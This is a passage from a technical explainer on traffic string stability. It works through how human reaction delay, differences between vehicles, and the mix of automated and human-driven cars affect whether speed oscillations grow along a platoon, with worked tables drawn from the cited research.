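(a2² − a3² − 2a1) + (1 − 2a2τ + a1τ²) ω²

The second bracket is positive for short delays, so fast oscillations are easier to damp than slow ones. The bracket turns negative when τ exceeds roughly 1/(2a2). The left-hand side then falls as the frequency rises, and may drop below zero before the ω² term of the full test raises it again. A driver can therefore damp slow and fast oscillations but amplify those in between.

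A driver's reaction delay does harm mainly when the car ahead slows down and speeds up again over several seconds. If that cycle takes seven seconds, a driver who reacts 0.9 seconds late is about an eighth of a cycle behind and is still braking when it is time to ease off. If the cycle takes a minute, the same driver is hardly out of step. If it takes only a second or two, the car's inertia keeps it from responding much.

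The delay drops out of the low-frequency limit only if the driver perceives everything equally late. Orosz and colleagues also analyse a driver who sees the gap and the speed difference late but knows their own speed immediately. Then the right-hand side of a2² − a3² ≥ 2a1 is multiplied by 1 + (a2 − a3)τ, so the delay makes slow oscillations harder to damp too. The effect is small for the drivers considered here, because a2 − a3 is only 0.1 or 0.2 per second.

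### A driver who is fine at 0.7 seconds and not at 0.9

In one of their cases, Hajdu and colleagues set a1 = 0.06, a2 = 0.75 and a3 = 0.65. This driver responds strongly to the speed of the car ahead and weakly to the gap, and keeps a time gap of 1.67 seconds. At low frequencies the left-hand side of the test is 0.02, so the driver passes narrowly there. The table gives the driver's gain for oscillations of four periods.

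| Period of the oscillation | No delay | Delay of 0.7 s | Delay of 0.9 s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 s | 0.94 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| 15 s | 0.83 | 0.98 | 1.03 |
| 7 s | 0.58 | 0.94 | 1.16 |
| 4 s | 0.38 | 0.70 | 0.79 |

With a delay of 0.7 seconds, the driver damps every oscillation, although far less than a driver with no delay would. With a delay of 0.9 seconds, the driver amplifies all oscillations with periods between about 5 and 24 seconds. At a period of seven seconds (0.9 radians per second), the gain is about 1.16, so ten such drivers in a row would enlarge that oscillation about 4.5 times. The shift from damping to amplifying occurs at a delay of about 0.75 seconds, well within the human range. It would be easy to miss in a test with slow speed changes, because at a period of 30 seconds the gain is nearly the same for both delays.

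### Why the time gap must be more than twice the delay

A driver with a delay of 0.9 seconds and a time gap of 1.67 seconds cannot damp every disturbance, whatever the values of a1, a2 and a3, which set how strongly the driver responds. String stability is possible only if the time gap h is greater than twice the delay τ. Hajdu and colleagues write this rule as τ < 1/(2κ), where κ is the rate at which the driver's desired speed rises with the gap, so that 1/κ equals h.

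The reason is clearest for a driver who hardly responds to the gap, so a1 is very small and a2 and a3 are close to some sensitivity λ. The low-frequency limit then requires λ to be at least 1/h, since a driver who keeps a short gap has to match the speed of the car ahead promptly. But because of the delay, the driver overcorrects unless λ is below 1/(2τ), as in the model of Chandler and colleagues. λ can meet both conditions only if 1/h is less than 1/(2τ), so h must be greater than 2τ.

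Responding more strongly to the gap does not help. To see why, substitute a3 = a2 − a1h, which is the definition of the time gap rearranged, into the delayed test. The left-hand side becomes

ω² − 2a1 cos ωτ − a1²h² + 2a2 (a1h − ω sin ωτ)

At the frequency where ω sin ωτ equals a1h, the last bracket is zero and a2 drops out. If the car is plant stable and a3 is not negative, ωτ is less than a quarter of a cycle at this frequency, and what remains of the test simplifies to

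h ≥ 2 tan(ωτ) / ω

The tangent of such an angle is larger than the angle, so the right-hand side is larger than 2τ. A driver with a time gap of 2τ or less therefore amplifies oscillations at this frequency, whatever the sensitivities are.

The same argument applies to any follower, human or automated, that responds only to the gap and the two speeds, all with the same delay. With the delays of 0.1 to 0.2 seconds that Orosz and colleagues give for computer-controlled vehicles, the smallest time gap that can be string stable is 0.2 to 0.4 seconds. Real systems can be slower. Hajdu and colleagues assume a total delay of 0.6 seconds for their automated car, which would need a time gap of more than 1.2 seconds if it responded only to the car ahead. An ACC system set to 0.8 seconds, the shortest gap in the international standard, can be string stable only if its total delay is under 0.4 seconds.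 The rule does not cover cars that receive the acceleration of the car ahead by radio, because this adds another term to the transfer function.

### The measured driver

Hajdu and colleagues take a human driver's parameters from experiments: a1 = 0.12, a2 = 0.6, a3 = 0.4 and a delay of 0.9 seconds. The time gap is again 1.67 seconds, less than twice the delay, so this driver must amplify some oscillations. The driver would amplify some even without a delay, because a2² − a3² − 2a1 is negative (−0.04).

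A human driver would amplify oscillations slightly even without a reaction delay, but the delay makes the amplification much worse. Without the delay, the peak gain would be about 1.012, and ten such drivers in a row would enlarge the worst oscillation by about 12 per cent. The delay raises the peak gain to about 1.075, at a period of roughly 15 seconds, so ten drivers in a row roughly double the oscillation. The driver amplifies any oscillation with a period longer than about nine seconds.

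A gain of 1.075 turns a swing of 4 km/h into one of 4.3 km/h, a difference that neither driver would be likely to notice. This makes the fault hard to correct by asking people to drive more carefully. The formula suggests a longer gap. For this delay, a time gap above 1.8 seconds makes string stability possible, but the driver would also need suitable sensitivities to achieve it.

### Do people make up for the delay by looking ahead?

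The models so far describe a driver who sees only the car in front and reacts to old information as if it were current. Real drivers can also see brake lights several cars ahead and allow for what will happen while they react. Treiber, Kesting and Helbing argue in *Delays, Inaccuracies and Anticipation in Microscopic Traffic Models* (2006) that drivers must do something like this. In dense traffic on German freeways, the most common headways are 0.9 to 1 second, about as long as a typical reaction time, and some drivers follow at 0.3 seconds, which is too close to be safe for anyone watching only the car in front.

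A small extension of the speed-difference model shows how looking ahead can help. Suppose each driver responds to the car ahead with sensitivity λ1 and to the second car ahead with sensitivity λ2. Rothery's limit for this case is that the sum of the two sensitivities, multiplied by the delay, should stay below 1/2. The limit on the total response is the same as before, so the benefit is not immediately apparent.

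Watching a second car ahead lets a driver keep a shorter time gap. When the line changes speed, the distance to the second car changes twice as much as the distance to the first, so the time gap in this model is 1/(λ1 + 2λ2). If the two sensitivities are equal, the limit allows a delay of up to three-quarters of the time gap, compared with half for a driver who watches one car. The shortest time gap for a delay of 0.9 seconds therefore falls from 1.8 seconds to 1.2. The driver sees the disturbance at the second car before it has passed through the first, which offsets part of the delay.

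Treiber and colleagues built a fuller model, in which drivers also extrapolate. The drivers estimate the current gap by subtracting the closing speed times the delay from the gap they saw, and estimate their own current speed from their acceleration. In one set of simulations, 100 identical cars followed a leader that slowed from 15.3 to 14 m/s, with a gap of about 1.7 seconds between cars.

When each driver watched only the car ahead, the platoon was string stable for delays of up to 0.8 seconds, close to half the gap. When each driver watched five cars ahead, it was string stable for delays of up to 1.3 seconds, and cars collided only when the delay exceeded 1.8 seconds. In a separate simulation of a road with a bottleneck, stability improved greatly as the number of cars watched rose from one to six, but hardly improved beyond that.

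In the bottleneck simulation, drivers who watched the five cars ahead and had a delay of 1.1 seconds produced stop-and-go waves. These waves had longer oscillations than those from a model with neither delay nor anticipation, and they agreed better with detector data from a freeway near Munich. The agreement is indirect support for the model at best, because different driving habits can produce similar waves. The simulation does explain why simple models without a delay often describe traffic well, since the effects of delay and anticipation roughly cancel.

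Later measurements of human drivers give stronger reason to doubt the prediction that they amplify disturbances. In *Human adaptive variability stabilises collective traffic dynamics*, Zhou, Jin and colleagues (2026) analysed a platoon of 25 human-driven cars in Hefei, China. In the run they show, the leader averaged about 39 km/h, and its small changes of speed faded along the line instead of growing into a wave. They also simulated a platoon using a model of commercial ACC fitted to real systems, and similar small changes grew into six separate bands of slow traffic.

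Their explanation rests more on how much room people leave than on looking ahead. They plotted spacing against speed and found that the upper edge of the human data, which reflects the most cautious following, rises more steeply above a certain speed. ACC systems showed no such bend. In the linear model, the time gap is the rate at which spacing rises with speed, so a steeper rise means a longer time gap, which allows for more delay. The lower edge of the human data stayed roughly straight, which suggests that most of the damping comes from cautious drivers, or from drivers in their cautious moments.

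One featured run is weak evidence about people in general, and it does not separate the effect of longer gaps from that of anticipation. It also does not conflict with the delayed gain test, which requires the driver's sensitivities, time gap and delay as inputs. A driver with a delay of 0.9 seconds can damp every oscillation by watching only the car ahead if the time gap is 2.5 seconds, but would have to anticipate if the gap were 1.5 seconds.

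## Why does a guarantee for identical cars fail when the cars differ?

In a platoon of identical cars, every follower has the same transfer function T, which is both the ratio of successive speeds and the ratio of successive spacing errors. A test of one car therefore covers the whole line. When the cars differ, each follower i has its own transfer function Tᵢ, and the two ratios are no longer equal.

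### Speeds and gaps stop agreeing

A follower's spacing error is its actual gap minus the gap it should have. The desired gap grows by hᵢ metres for each extra metre per second of the car's own speed, so for small disturbances

Eᵢ = Yᵢ₋₁ − (1 + hᵢs) Yᵢ = [1 − (1 + hᵢs)Tᵢ] Yᵢ₋₁

The same formula holds for the next car, which follows Yᵢ instead of Yᵢ₋₁. Dividing one by the other gives

Eᵢ₊₁ / Eᵢ = Tᵢ × [1 − (1 + hᵢ₊₁s)Tᵢ₊₁] / [1 − (1 + hᵢs)Tᵢ]

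If the two cars are identical, the brackets cancel and only T remains. In *String Stability of Heterogeneous Platoons with Non-connected Automated Vehicles*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2017) derive an equivalent formula for ACC cars with sensor delays and actuator lags. They point out that speed-based and gap-based tests give the same result only in a homogeneous platoon.

Two cars that use the earlier ACC law can both damp every oscillation and still have different spacing errors. Suppose car A has k1 = 1, k2 = 0.6 and a time gap of 1 second, and car B has k1 = 0.25, k2 = 0.3 and a time gap of 2 seconds. B corrects its gap more gently, so it needs a larger error to produce the same acceleration. When the whole line accelerates steadily at 0.5 m/s², A's gap is 0.2 metres too wide and B's is 0.8 metres too wide. In a slow oscillation, the spacing error therefore grows nearly fourfold from an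 A to a B behind it, and drops to about a quarter from a B to an A behind it. If the two types alternate, the spacing error rises and falls all the way down the line, even though the swings in speed shrink at every car.

*String Stability Analysis for Heterogeneous Vehicle Strings* (Shaw and Hedrick, 2007) describes this unevenness as a general property of unlike vehicles, whether or not the line is string stable. In a string-stable line of identical cars, the first follower has the largest spacing error, so a designer can choose a safe distance for that car and use it for the rest. When the cars differ, the largest error may occur anywhere in the line, so a distance that is safe for the first follower may be too short for another car.

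Shaw and Hedrick studied cars that keep a constant distance and use information about both the leader and the car ahead. They found necessary and sufficient conditions for string stability, and showed that a platoon of any length, with vehicle types in any order, can meet them. A companion paper, *Controller design for string stable heterogeneous vehicle strings* (2007), turns the conditions into a design procedure and works out the spacing that safety requires. A guarantee is therefore possible even when cars differ, but this one requires every follower to have a known controller and data about the leader, and human drivers have neither.

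The two tests can also disagree in the opposite direction. In *A Cooperative Implementation of Mesh Stability in Vehicular Platoons*, Qiu, Liu and colleagues (2026) consider automated cars that keep a constant distance and receive the acceleration of the car ahead. Identical settings give a gain of 1 at best, so the researchers vary the settings with each car's place in the line and prove that spacing errors then shrink from each car to the next. Slow changes of speed still grow, because the design needs a feedforward setting (k3) below 1, and by the earlier condition any constant-distance car with such a setting amplifies them.

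*L2 and L∞ stability analysis of heterogeneous traffic* (Monteil, Bouroche and Leith, 2016) derives a single transfer function for both gaps and speeds, but one step of the derivation gives a car and the car ahead the same dynamics, so the result is right only for identical neighbours. The paper's results for speed do not depend on that step.

### The driver behind a certified car

An automated car that damps every oscillation passes on a smaller swing than it receives, but it does not change the gain of the driver behind it. Hajdu and colleagues measured a driver with a gain of about 1.075 for oscillations with a period of 15 seconds. If an automated car reduces a 10 km/h swing at this period to 5 km/h and ten such drivers follow it, the first increases the swing to about 5.4 km/h and the tenth brings it back above 10 km/h.

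That driver is fairly ordinary, at least in models. Monteil and colleagues used driver parameters estimated from vehicle trajectories on the US 101 freeway during the morning peak. For a car with average parameters at about 60 km/h, the left-hand side of the earlier condition, a2² − a3² − 2a1, is −0.063. The car therefore amplifies slow oscillations, even though their model leaves out reaction delay.

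An automated car can make up for a driver who amplifies disturbances if it damps them enough at the same frequencies. In an example from Monteil and colleagues, the driver's gain peaks at 1.06 and the automated car's largest gain is 1. The driver's peak occurs at a period of about 36 seconds, where the automated car's gain works out to 0.87, so the pair has a gain of about 0.93 there. The combined gain never exceeds 1 at any frequency. Multiplying the two largest gains would give 1.06 and wrongly suggest that the pair amplifies, so engineers multiply the gains at each frequency first and then look for the largest value.

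Treating every driver as average can also underestimate how much a platoon amplifies an oscillation. The driver in the earlier example damped seven-second oscillations with a delay of 0.7 seconds and amplified them with a delay of 0.9 seconds. One driver with each delay multiplies such an oscillation by 1.09 in total, whereas two drivers with the average delay of 0.8 seconds multiply it by 1.08. This small difference compounds over a long line. Montanino and Punzo (2021), in *On string stability of a mixed and heterogeneous traffic flow*, report that the only string-stability condition earlier researchers had derived for unlike vehicles in a car-following model was inaccurate. Their method passes the whole probability distribution of the drivers' parameters through the transfer functions.

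### CACC depends on the car ahead

A CACC car's response depends partly on its neighbour, so the same car can be string stable in one place in the line and not in another.

The filtered CACC design described earlier has a transfer function of 1/(1 + hs) because the dynamics of the two cars cancel. If their engines and brakes respond with different lags, the result is instead

T(s) = (K + s² + L₁s³) / [(1 + hs)(K + s² + L₂s³)]

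where L₁ is the lag of the car ahead, L₂ is the follower's own lag and K is the part of the controller that corrects spacing errors. Take K = 0.2 + 0.7s and a time gap of 0.5 seconds. When both vehicles have a lag of 0.1 seconds, the follower's gain for a nine-second oscillation is 0.94. If the follower is a truck with a lag of 0.6 seconds, the gain rises to about 1.26. The truck receives the right command at the right time but carries it out late. With the truck in front and the car behind, the gain peaks at only 1.08, for oscillations of about a second and a half.

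According to *An adaptive approach to cooperative longitudinal platooning of heterogeneous vehicles*, a crucial limitation of CACC is that engineers could prove string stability only for vehicles with identical driveline dynamics. The paper's controller adapts to unknown differences between vehicles and switches to a form of ACC when communication fails. A "dwell time" limits how often it can switch.

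A more basic problem in a mixed platoon is that the car ahead may have no radio. The CACC car must then run as an ordinary ACC car for as long as that car stays ahead. According to *Robust model predictive cooperative adaptive cruise control subject to V2V impairments*, the radioed feedforward may supply about 80 per cent of the total control action. The earlier CACC law, with k1 = 1, k2 = 0.6, k3 = 0.8 and a time gap of 0.5 seconds, has a gain of 0.80 for a nine-second oscillation when it has the radio signal. Without the signal, the gain at the same time gap rises to 1.17, and the car would need a time gap of at least 0.94 seconds to be string stable again.

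While automated cars are few, most CACC cars will follow a car that transmits nothing. If three cars in ten have CACC, the order is random and nobody else has a radio, seven in ten CACC cars will be in this position. The order also matters, because two of the CACC cars just described together multiply the amplitude of a nine-second oscillation by 1.17² = 1.38 if each follows a human-driven car, but by 1.17 × 0.80 = 0.94 if one follows the other. Jia, Ngoduy and Vu (2018) derive a stability condition that depends on the order of the vehicle types, the automated share and the random radio delays in *A multiclass microscopic model for heterogeneous platoon with vehicle-to-vehicle communication*.

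Radio links between equipped cars can also fail while driving. The guarantee of Aguilera and colleagues still holds if some messages arrive later than the worst-case limit, but a link can stay poor for a while or drop out completely. Designing for the worst possible network would mean keeping a long gap between cars all the time, which would lose the advantage of having a radio.

*Cooperative Adaptive Cruise Control with Variable Time Headway for Graceful Degradation* (Böhm, Schöneberg and colleagues, 2026) instead describes a controller that lengthens the car's time gap as the network gets worse. A follower that responds only to the car directly ahead needs a time gap equal to its adaptation time, which is how long it takes to adapt to a change of speed ahead. It can follow more closely if it responds to a weighted average of the speeds of the two cars ahead, because the farther car changes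 speed sooner. For identical cars, the paper's condition allows a gap as short as half the adaptation time, so a car with an adaptation time of 1 second can use a gap of 0.6 seconds. If messages take 0.3 seconds to arrive, the adaptation time is in effect 1.3 seconds, and the gap must grow to at least 0.65 seconds. If the link fails completely, the gap must grow to 1 second.

Böhm and colleagues proved that each car remains stable while its gap and the radio delay vary, and tested the scheme in simulation and on small-scale vehicles. They leave open how the car should decide between widening the gap and waiting out a brief interruption. At 108 km/h, widening the gap from 0.6 seconds to 1 second adds 12 metres, and the car can do that only by driving more slowly than the car ahead, say 2 m/s slower for six seconds. The drivers behind then have to react to a slowdown that nothing further ahead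 has caused.

### Disturbances that start further back

The disturbance has so far come from the front, but it can start at any car, for instance when a driver glances at a phone or brakes for a merging car. On an open road, the vehicles ahead of that driver carry on as before, and in the equations of Monteil and colleagues they stay exactly at steady speed. An automated car further forward therefore never meets the disturbance and cannot damp it. On a ring road, the disturbance travels round and eventually reaches the automated car, which is one reason to be careful when applying ring-road results to open roads. Bahavarnia and Taha, for example, define string stability on a ring by whether any disturbance grows over time.

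An automated car can still influence the people behind it, because they follow it. *Leading Cruise Control in Mixed Traffic Flow* (2020) describes an automated car that receives data from human-driven vehicles both ahead and behind. The paper proves that, under a mild condition, the motion of the vehicles behind is completely controllable, meaning that the automated car could in principle return their speeds and gaps to steady driving after any small disturbance. A fuller study with the same title looks at a car with two vehicles ahead and two behind. More combinations of controller settings kept traffic stable when the car used data from the vehicles behind than when it used data from those ahead. Adding data from just one vehicle behind also noticeably widened the range of settings that worked for the data from ahead.

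Controllability is of limited use here. If the fifth driver behind the automated car brakes, any correction has to pass through the first four drivers, each with a reaction delay. By the time it reaches the fifth, the slowdown, which travels at about the same speed, has moved through the sixth and seventh. The correction can help traffic recover, but it cannot catch the front of the wave, so stopping the wave requires another automated car further back.

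### What the replacement definitions require

A single driver who amplifies disturbances breaks strict string stability, and the automated cars cannot restore it. Researchers have therefore turned to weaker definitions for mixed platoons.

The most common weaker condition is head-to-tail string stability, which requires only that the disturbance at the last vehicle be no larger than at the first. If each car responds only to the car ahead, the product of all the followers' gains must be at most 1 at every frequency. Wang and colleagues illustrate the condition with a simulated platoon of three ACC followers behind a leader whose speed oscillates. The second follower amplifies the spacing error, but the third damps it enough for the platoon to meet the head-to-tail condition despite failing the strict one.

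Wang and colleagues compare the spacing error of the last follower with that of the first. The brackets of all the cars in between cancel, so the result depends heavily on which two cars are at the ends. With car A at the front and car B at the back, the last spacing error in a slow oscillation would be nearly four times the first, even if every car damped the speed oscillation. Comparing speeds instead avoids this problem.

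*Suppressing secondary shock waves in jam-absorption driving via string-stable support vehicles* (2025) applies the definition to jam-absorption driving, in which a car slows down early so that a jam ahead can clear before it arrives. This slowing is itself a disturbance and can start a second jam further back. The paper's solution is to place string-stable support vehicles among the traffic behind, and to choose their number and time gap so that the whole group is head-to-tail string stable.

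The same paper avoids calling this property "weak" string stability because the term's meaning varies between works. Monteil and colleagues use it for a comparison between any two chosen vehicles, such as the first and the third. Qiu and colleagues use it to mean "eventual" string stability, in which the disturbance may exceed the leader's near the front but not at any vehicle beyond a certain position.

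*Stabilizing mixed vehicular platoons with connected automated vehicles* (Zhou, Ahn and colleagues, 2020) applies the head-to-tail test to every consecutive subset of the platoon to catch disturbances that grow in the middle of the line. Taken literally, this is as demanding as strict string stability, because a driver and the car ahead also form a subset. A platoon with a driver who amplifies disturbances can never pass all the tests, so the paper's controller is designed to increase the number of subsets that pass.

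| Definition | Requirement | What it still allows |
|---|---|---|
| Strict | No follower amplifies any oscillation | Larger momentary peaks |
| Head-to-tail | The last vehicle's swing is no larger than the first's | Growth inside the line; growth of disturbances that start there |
| Eventual | No vehicle beyond a certain position exceeds the leader's swing | Growth near the front |
| Every consecutive subset | Every run of neighbouring vehicles passes the head-to-tail test | The same as strict, if pairs count |

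A definition of string stability can also let disturbances act on individual vehicles anywhere in the line. *Robust Lateral String Stability and Error Attenuation for Heterogeneous Vehicle Platoons* (2026) cites one such definition, disturbance string stability. It is closer to real traffic, but it requires more of each car, as Farnam and Sarlette showed for identical vehicles.

### One automated car and three drivers

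Suppose four cars follow a leader whose speed swings 10 km/h above and below its average every 15 seconds. Three have human drivers, each with a gain of 1.075. The fourth is automated and has a gain of 0.8 at that frequency, which the ACC law with k1 = 1 and k2 = 0.6 achieves with a time gap of about 1.75 seconds. The overall gain is 0.8 × 1.075³, or 0.99, so the platoon just passes the head-to-tail test at this frequency. The order of the cars doesn't affect the overall gain, but it does affect the swings of individual cars. The table shows each follower's swing in km/h.

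| Place of the automated car | 1st follower | 2nd follower | 3rd follower | 4th follower | Consecutive subsets that pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 8.0 | 8.6 | 9.2 | 9.9 | 4 of 10 |
| Second | 10.8 | 8.6 | 9.2 | 9.9 | 6 of 10 |
| Third | 10.8 | 11.6 | 9.2 | 9.9 | 6 of 10 |
| Fourth | 10.8 | 11.6 | 12.4 | 9.9 | 4 of 10 |

Putting the automated car first keeps everyone's swing from exceeding the leader's, whereas putting it last leaves the third driver with a swing 1.24 times the leader's. The last column suggests, however, that the front is not always the best position. With the automated car there, all six subsets without it fail, so a disturbance that starts with one of the drivers grows unchecked. An automated car in second or third place is in the path of more of the possible disturbances. The best position therefore depends on where disturbances usually begin, which head-to-tail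 stability does not measure.

With a fourth driver, the overall gain rises to 1.07 and the guarantee fails, again in any order. A head-to-tail guarantee covers only a particular group of vehicles, and on a real road there is usually another driver behind that group. Finding how many drivers one automated car can offset across all frequencies requires a separate calculation.

The strongest argument for head-to-tail stability is that mixed platoons can achieve it. Under strict stability, a line of uncontrolled traffic and a line in which an automated car removes most of the disturbance would both count as unstable, leaving engineers without an achievable target. Monteil and colleagues tuned automated cars in simulations where drivers differed from one another, and found that a very small share of automated cars was enough to improve traffic stability considerably.

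On the other hand, a platoon can pass the head-to-tail test while drivers inside it brake hard. Suppose ten of these drivers follow the same leader, with one automated car at the end. The tenth driver's speed swing is about 21 km/h, and if the linear model still holds, that driver's peak braking is 2.4 m/s², compared with 1.2 m/s² for the leader. An automated car with a gain of 0.48 would bring the last swing below 10 km/h, so the platoon would count as head-to-tail string stable. With the ACC law above, that gain would require a time gap of about four seconds. The automated car would not help the ten drivers, since they are all ahead of it.

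### Energy or peak?

All the definitions above also depend on how we measure the size of a disturbance. The gain tests limit its energy, which is the square of the disturbance added up over time (L2). The peak (L∞) matters more to a driver close behind another car, because a single deep drop in speed can cause a collision. Monteil and colleagues explain that most researchers use energy because an energy limit translates directly into a limit on the H-infinity norm.

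The energy of a speed drop, meaning its square integrated over time, can fall from one car to the next while the drop gets deeper. Suppose a car drives 5 m/s too slowly for 4 seconds, and the car behind it drives 6 m/s too slowly for 2.5 seconds and then 1 m/s too slowly for another 5 seconds. Both lose 20 metres, as they must if the gap between them returns to its original length. The energy falls from 100 to 95 m²/s, but the peak speed drop grows by a fifth. Montanino, Monteil and Punzo (2021), in *From homogeneous to heterogeneous traffic flows*, examine when an energy-based test misses a growing speed drop, and conclude that the peak is the most appropriate measure for safety.

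The peak test is stricter because it also requires that a car's response to a sudden kick never changes sign. In the model without delay, this rules out any car with a2² below 4a1, because such a car oscillates as it settles. Car A is one of these. It damps every oscillation, but if the car ahead abruptly speeds up by 10 km/h and holds its new speed, car A overshoots it by about 2 per cent. Under the worst possible sequence of speed changes, its peak would be about 4 per cent larger than that of the car ahead. Böhm and colleagues build on earlier proofs that string stability is not enough to prevent collisions in all situations, and that a follower also needs to be "externally positive", which is the same requirement that its response never changes sign.

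Differences between drivers affect both measures. Montanino and colleagues calculated these measures for large numbers of simulated platoons, with driver and vehicle parameters drawn from probability distributions. On average, differences between vehicles made a platoon more string unstable. But among the unstable platoons, those with identical vehicles were much worse. This is probably because identical drivers all amplify the same frequency most, whereas the frequencies that different drivers amplify most are spread out. The results also depended on the shape of the distributions and the correlations between parameters, so a designer who knows only the average driver could overestimate or underestimate the platoon's stability.

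Results from a short line of cars can also be misleading. Monteil and colleagues simulated identical cars that fail the gain test, with the first car braking at 1 m/s² for five seconds. The peak of the disturbance shrank over the first few followers and began to grow only further back.

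## How many human drivers can one automated car compensate for?

In the earlier example, one automated car offset three human drivers but not four. That count held only for oscillations with a period of 15 seconds, and the number varies a lot with the period.

### Adding logarithms

Logarithms turn the product of the followers' gains into a sum, so a platoon is head-to-tail string stable if the logarithms of its followers' gains add up to at most zero at every frequency. A car adds a positive number to this sum if it amplifies an oscillation and a negative number if it damps it. In the earlier example, each driver's gain of 1.075 contributes 0.072 and the automated car's gain of 0.8 contributes −0.223. The automated car can therefore offset 0.223/0.072, or 3.1, drivers.

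Wu, Bayen and Mehta, in *Stabilizing traffic with autonomous vehicles* (2018), turn this into a general count. If the drivers are all alike, the number that one automated car can offset is

N = the smallest value of −ln|T_A(iω)| / ln|T_H(iω)|

where T_A is the automated car's transfer function and T_H is the driver's. The search covers only the frequencies at which the driver amplifies, since no one has to offset a driver who damps. The platoon then needs one automated car for every N drivers, so the minimum automated share is 1/(1 + N).

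If the drivers differ, the average of their logarithms replaces ln|T_H|.

### A worked case

Bahavarnia and Taha consider drivers with a1 = 0.942, a2 = 1.5 and a3 = 0.9, who react without delay. They restrict each of the automated car's settings to between 0.8 and 2, and the best choice in that range is a1 = 0.8, a2 = 2 and a3 = 0.8. The table gives both gains for oscillations of different periods.

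| Period | Driver's gain | Automated car's gain | Drivers that one automated car offsets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 s | 1.008 | 0.716 | 40 |
| 14 s | 1.024 | 0.813 | 8.7 |
| 20 s | 1.018 | 0.891 | 6.5 |
| 30 s | 1.010 | 0.946 | 5.8 |
| 60 s | 1.003 | 0.985 | 5.6 |
| Longer still | Approaches 1 | Approaches 1 | Approaches 5.5 |

The driver amplifies 14-second oscillations most, but the slowest oscillations decide the count. The driver hardly amplifies these, but the automated car hardly damps them either. For very slow oscillations, the logarithm of a car's gain is approximately

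ln|T(iω)| ≈ −(ω²/2) × (a2² − a3² − 2a1) / a1²

The factor ω²/2 is the same for every car, so the comparison depends only on the last fraction. This is 2.75 for the automated car and −0.50 for the driver, so one automated car offsets 5.5 drivers. The minimum share of automated cars is therefore 15.4 per cent. A group of 24 drivers needs 4.4 automated cars, or five in practice.

Spacing the automated cars evenly limits how much an oscillation grows between them. Six of these drivers in a row enlarge a 14-second oscillation by about 15 per cent, whereas all 24 in a row would enlarge it by about 77 per cent. The head-to-tail gain is the same in both cases.

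The driver model comes from *Smoothing Traffic Flow via Control of Autonomous Vehicles* (Zheng, Wang and Li, 2018). In it, a driver's desired speed rises with the gap, and the settings above describe the driver at 54 km/h, where the rise is steepest. At speeds below about 19 km/h or above about 89 km/h, the same driver damps every oscillation, so the platoon would need no automated cars. The 15.4 per cent requirement is therefore for the least stable traffic in the model.

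### A longer time gap offsets more drivers

The count also depends on the lower limit of 0.8 for a1, which measures how strongly the automated car responds to its gap. In the linear model the time gap is (a2 − a3)/a1, so a smaller a1 gives a longer time gap. The next table keeps a2 = 2 and a3 = 0.8 and varies a1.

| a1 | Time gap | Drivers offset | Minimum automated share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 1.5 s | 5.5 | 15.4% |
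| 0.4 | 3 s | 21 | 4.5% |
| 0.2 | 6 s | 32 | 3.0% |

The car in the last row compensates for nearly six times as many drivers as the car in the first row, but its gap has to change much more. If the whole line speeds up by 10 km/h, the gap grows by 17 metres for the car in the last row and by 4 metres for the car in the first. On a road with several lanes, other drivers would probably move into the extra space.

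Monteil and colleagues ran into the same limit when they optimised three automated cars among drivers who differed from one another. Designing for an additional, imaginary driver who amplifies disturbances made the real platoon more stable, but the limit on the time gap still restricted the automated cars. Raising that limit from 3 to 5 seconds allowed the three cars to keep the disturbance at the 30th vehicle no larger than at the first.

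Wu and colleagues report that one automated car can compensate for up to 16 human drivers in all traffic conditions, an automated share of about 6 per cent. They use a different driver model, again without delay, and set no minimum for the automated car's response to its gap. Their optimal settings are a2 = 0.303 and a3 = 0.103, with a1 equal to zero to three decimal places. A car with a1 of exactly zero ignores its gap, so when the car ahead permanently speeds up by 10 km/h, it speeds up by only 3.4 km/h and falls steadily further behind.

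Their optimisation limits how far the gap may stray, but they derive this limit for a sudden jump in the position of the car ahead, as when another car changes lanes, and not for a lasting change of speed. The 6 per cent figure therefore applies to a car that stays close to a known average speed, rather than one that follows whatever is in front of it.

### What a reaction delay does to the count

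The drivers considered so far react instantly. A reaction delay changes a driver's gain according to the delayed gain test, and the counting rule then works as before. The table below shows the results when Bahavarnia and Taha's drivers have a delay but their original automated car still responds instantly.

| Driver's delay | Period that decides the count | Drivers offset | Minimum automated share |
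|---|---|---|---|
| None | The longest | 5.5 | 15% |
| 0.2 s | About 30 to 40 s | 5.5 | 15% |
| 0.4 s | 5.7 s | 3.6 | 22% |
| 0.6 s | 3.7 s | 0.8 | 55% |

A short delay in the driver's response makes almost no difference to how many drivers one automated car can compensate for, because the slowest oscillations set that limit and the delay hardly affects them. By 0.4 seconds, the driver amplifies oscillations with periods of a few seconds so strongly that these set the limit instead. At a period of 5.7 seconds (about 1.1 radians per second), the driver's gain is 1.19 and the automated car's is 0.53. If the automated car also has a delay of 0.2 seconds, the minimum share of automated cars rises from 22 to 26 per cent.

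The table stops at 0.6 seconds because these drivers keep a time gap of only 0.64 seconds. They would lose plant stability with a delay of more than about 0.74 seconds, so they are a poor model of people who react in 0.9 seconds.

The driver measured by Hajdu and colleagues has a delay of 0.9 seconds and a time gap of 1.67 seconds. The original automated car can offset only one such driver, so the minimum share of automated cars is about 50 per cent. This limit comes from the slowest oscillations, not from the delay. The driver responds weakly to the gap (a1 = 0.12), and the fraction that governs slow oscillations is −2.78, compared with −0.50 for Bahavarnia and Taha's driver. An automated car with a time gap of 3 seconds can offset between five and six of these drivers.

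Counts from different papers are hard to compare because they depend on the driver model. For the same automated car, two plausible driver models give minimum shares of automated cars of 15 and 50 per cent.

Li and colleagues extended the work of Wu and colleagues to drivers who react late and differ from one another. They found that one automated car can then stabilise fewer drivers, and concluded that both delay and differences between drivers reduce that number. But they set each driver's delay to 1/(2500α), where α is the driver's sensitivity. With their average sensitivity of 0.04 per second, the delay is 0.01 seconds. They also print this average as 0.41, which would make the delay 0.001 seconds.

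Human delays are roughly 40 to 150 times longer than 0.01 seconds. In the worked case, a 0.01-second delay would leave the minimum share at 15.4 per cent, so the reduction that Li and colleagues found probably comes almost entirely from the differences between drivers. Delay can lower the count, as they claim and the table shows, but their experiment gives little evidence of how much it does so for real people.

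### Why a ring road needs fewer automated cars

Much of the theory about small numbers of automated cars concerns a ring road, where the first car follows the last. Researchers like this arrangement because the number of cars on the ring fixes their average spacing, and because a ring of twenty cars, one of them automated, can represent an endless road on which every twentieth car is automated. Physical experiments have also used rings.

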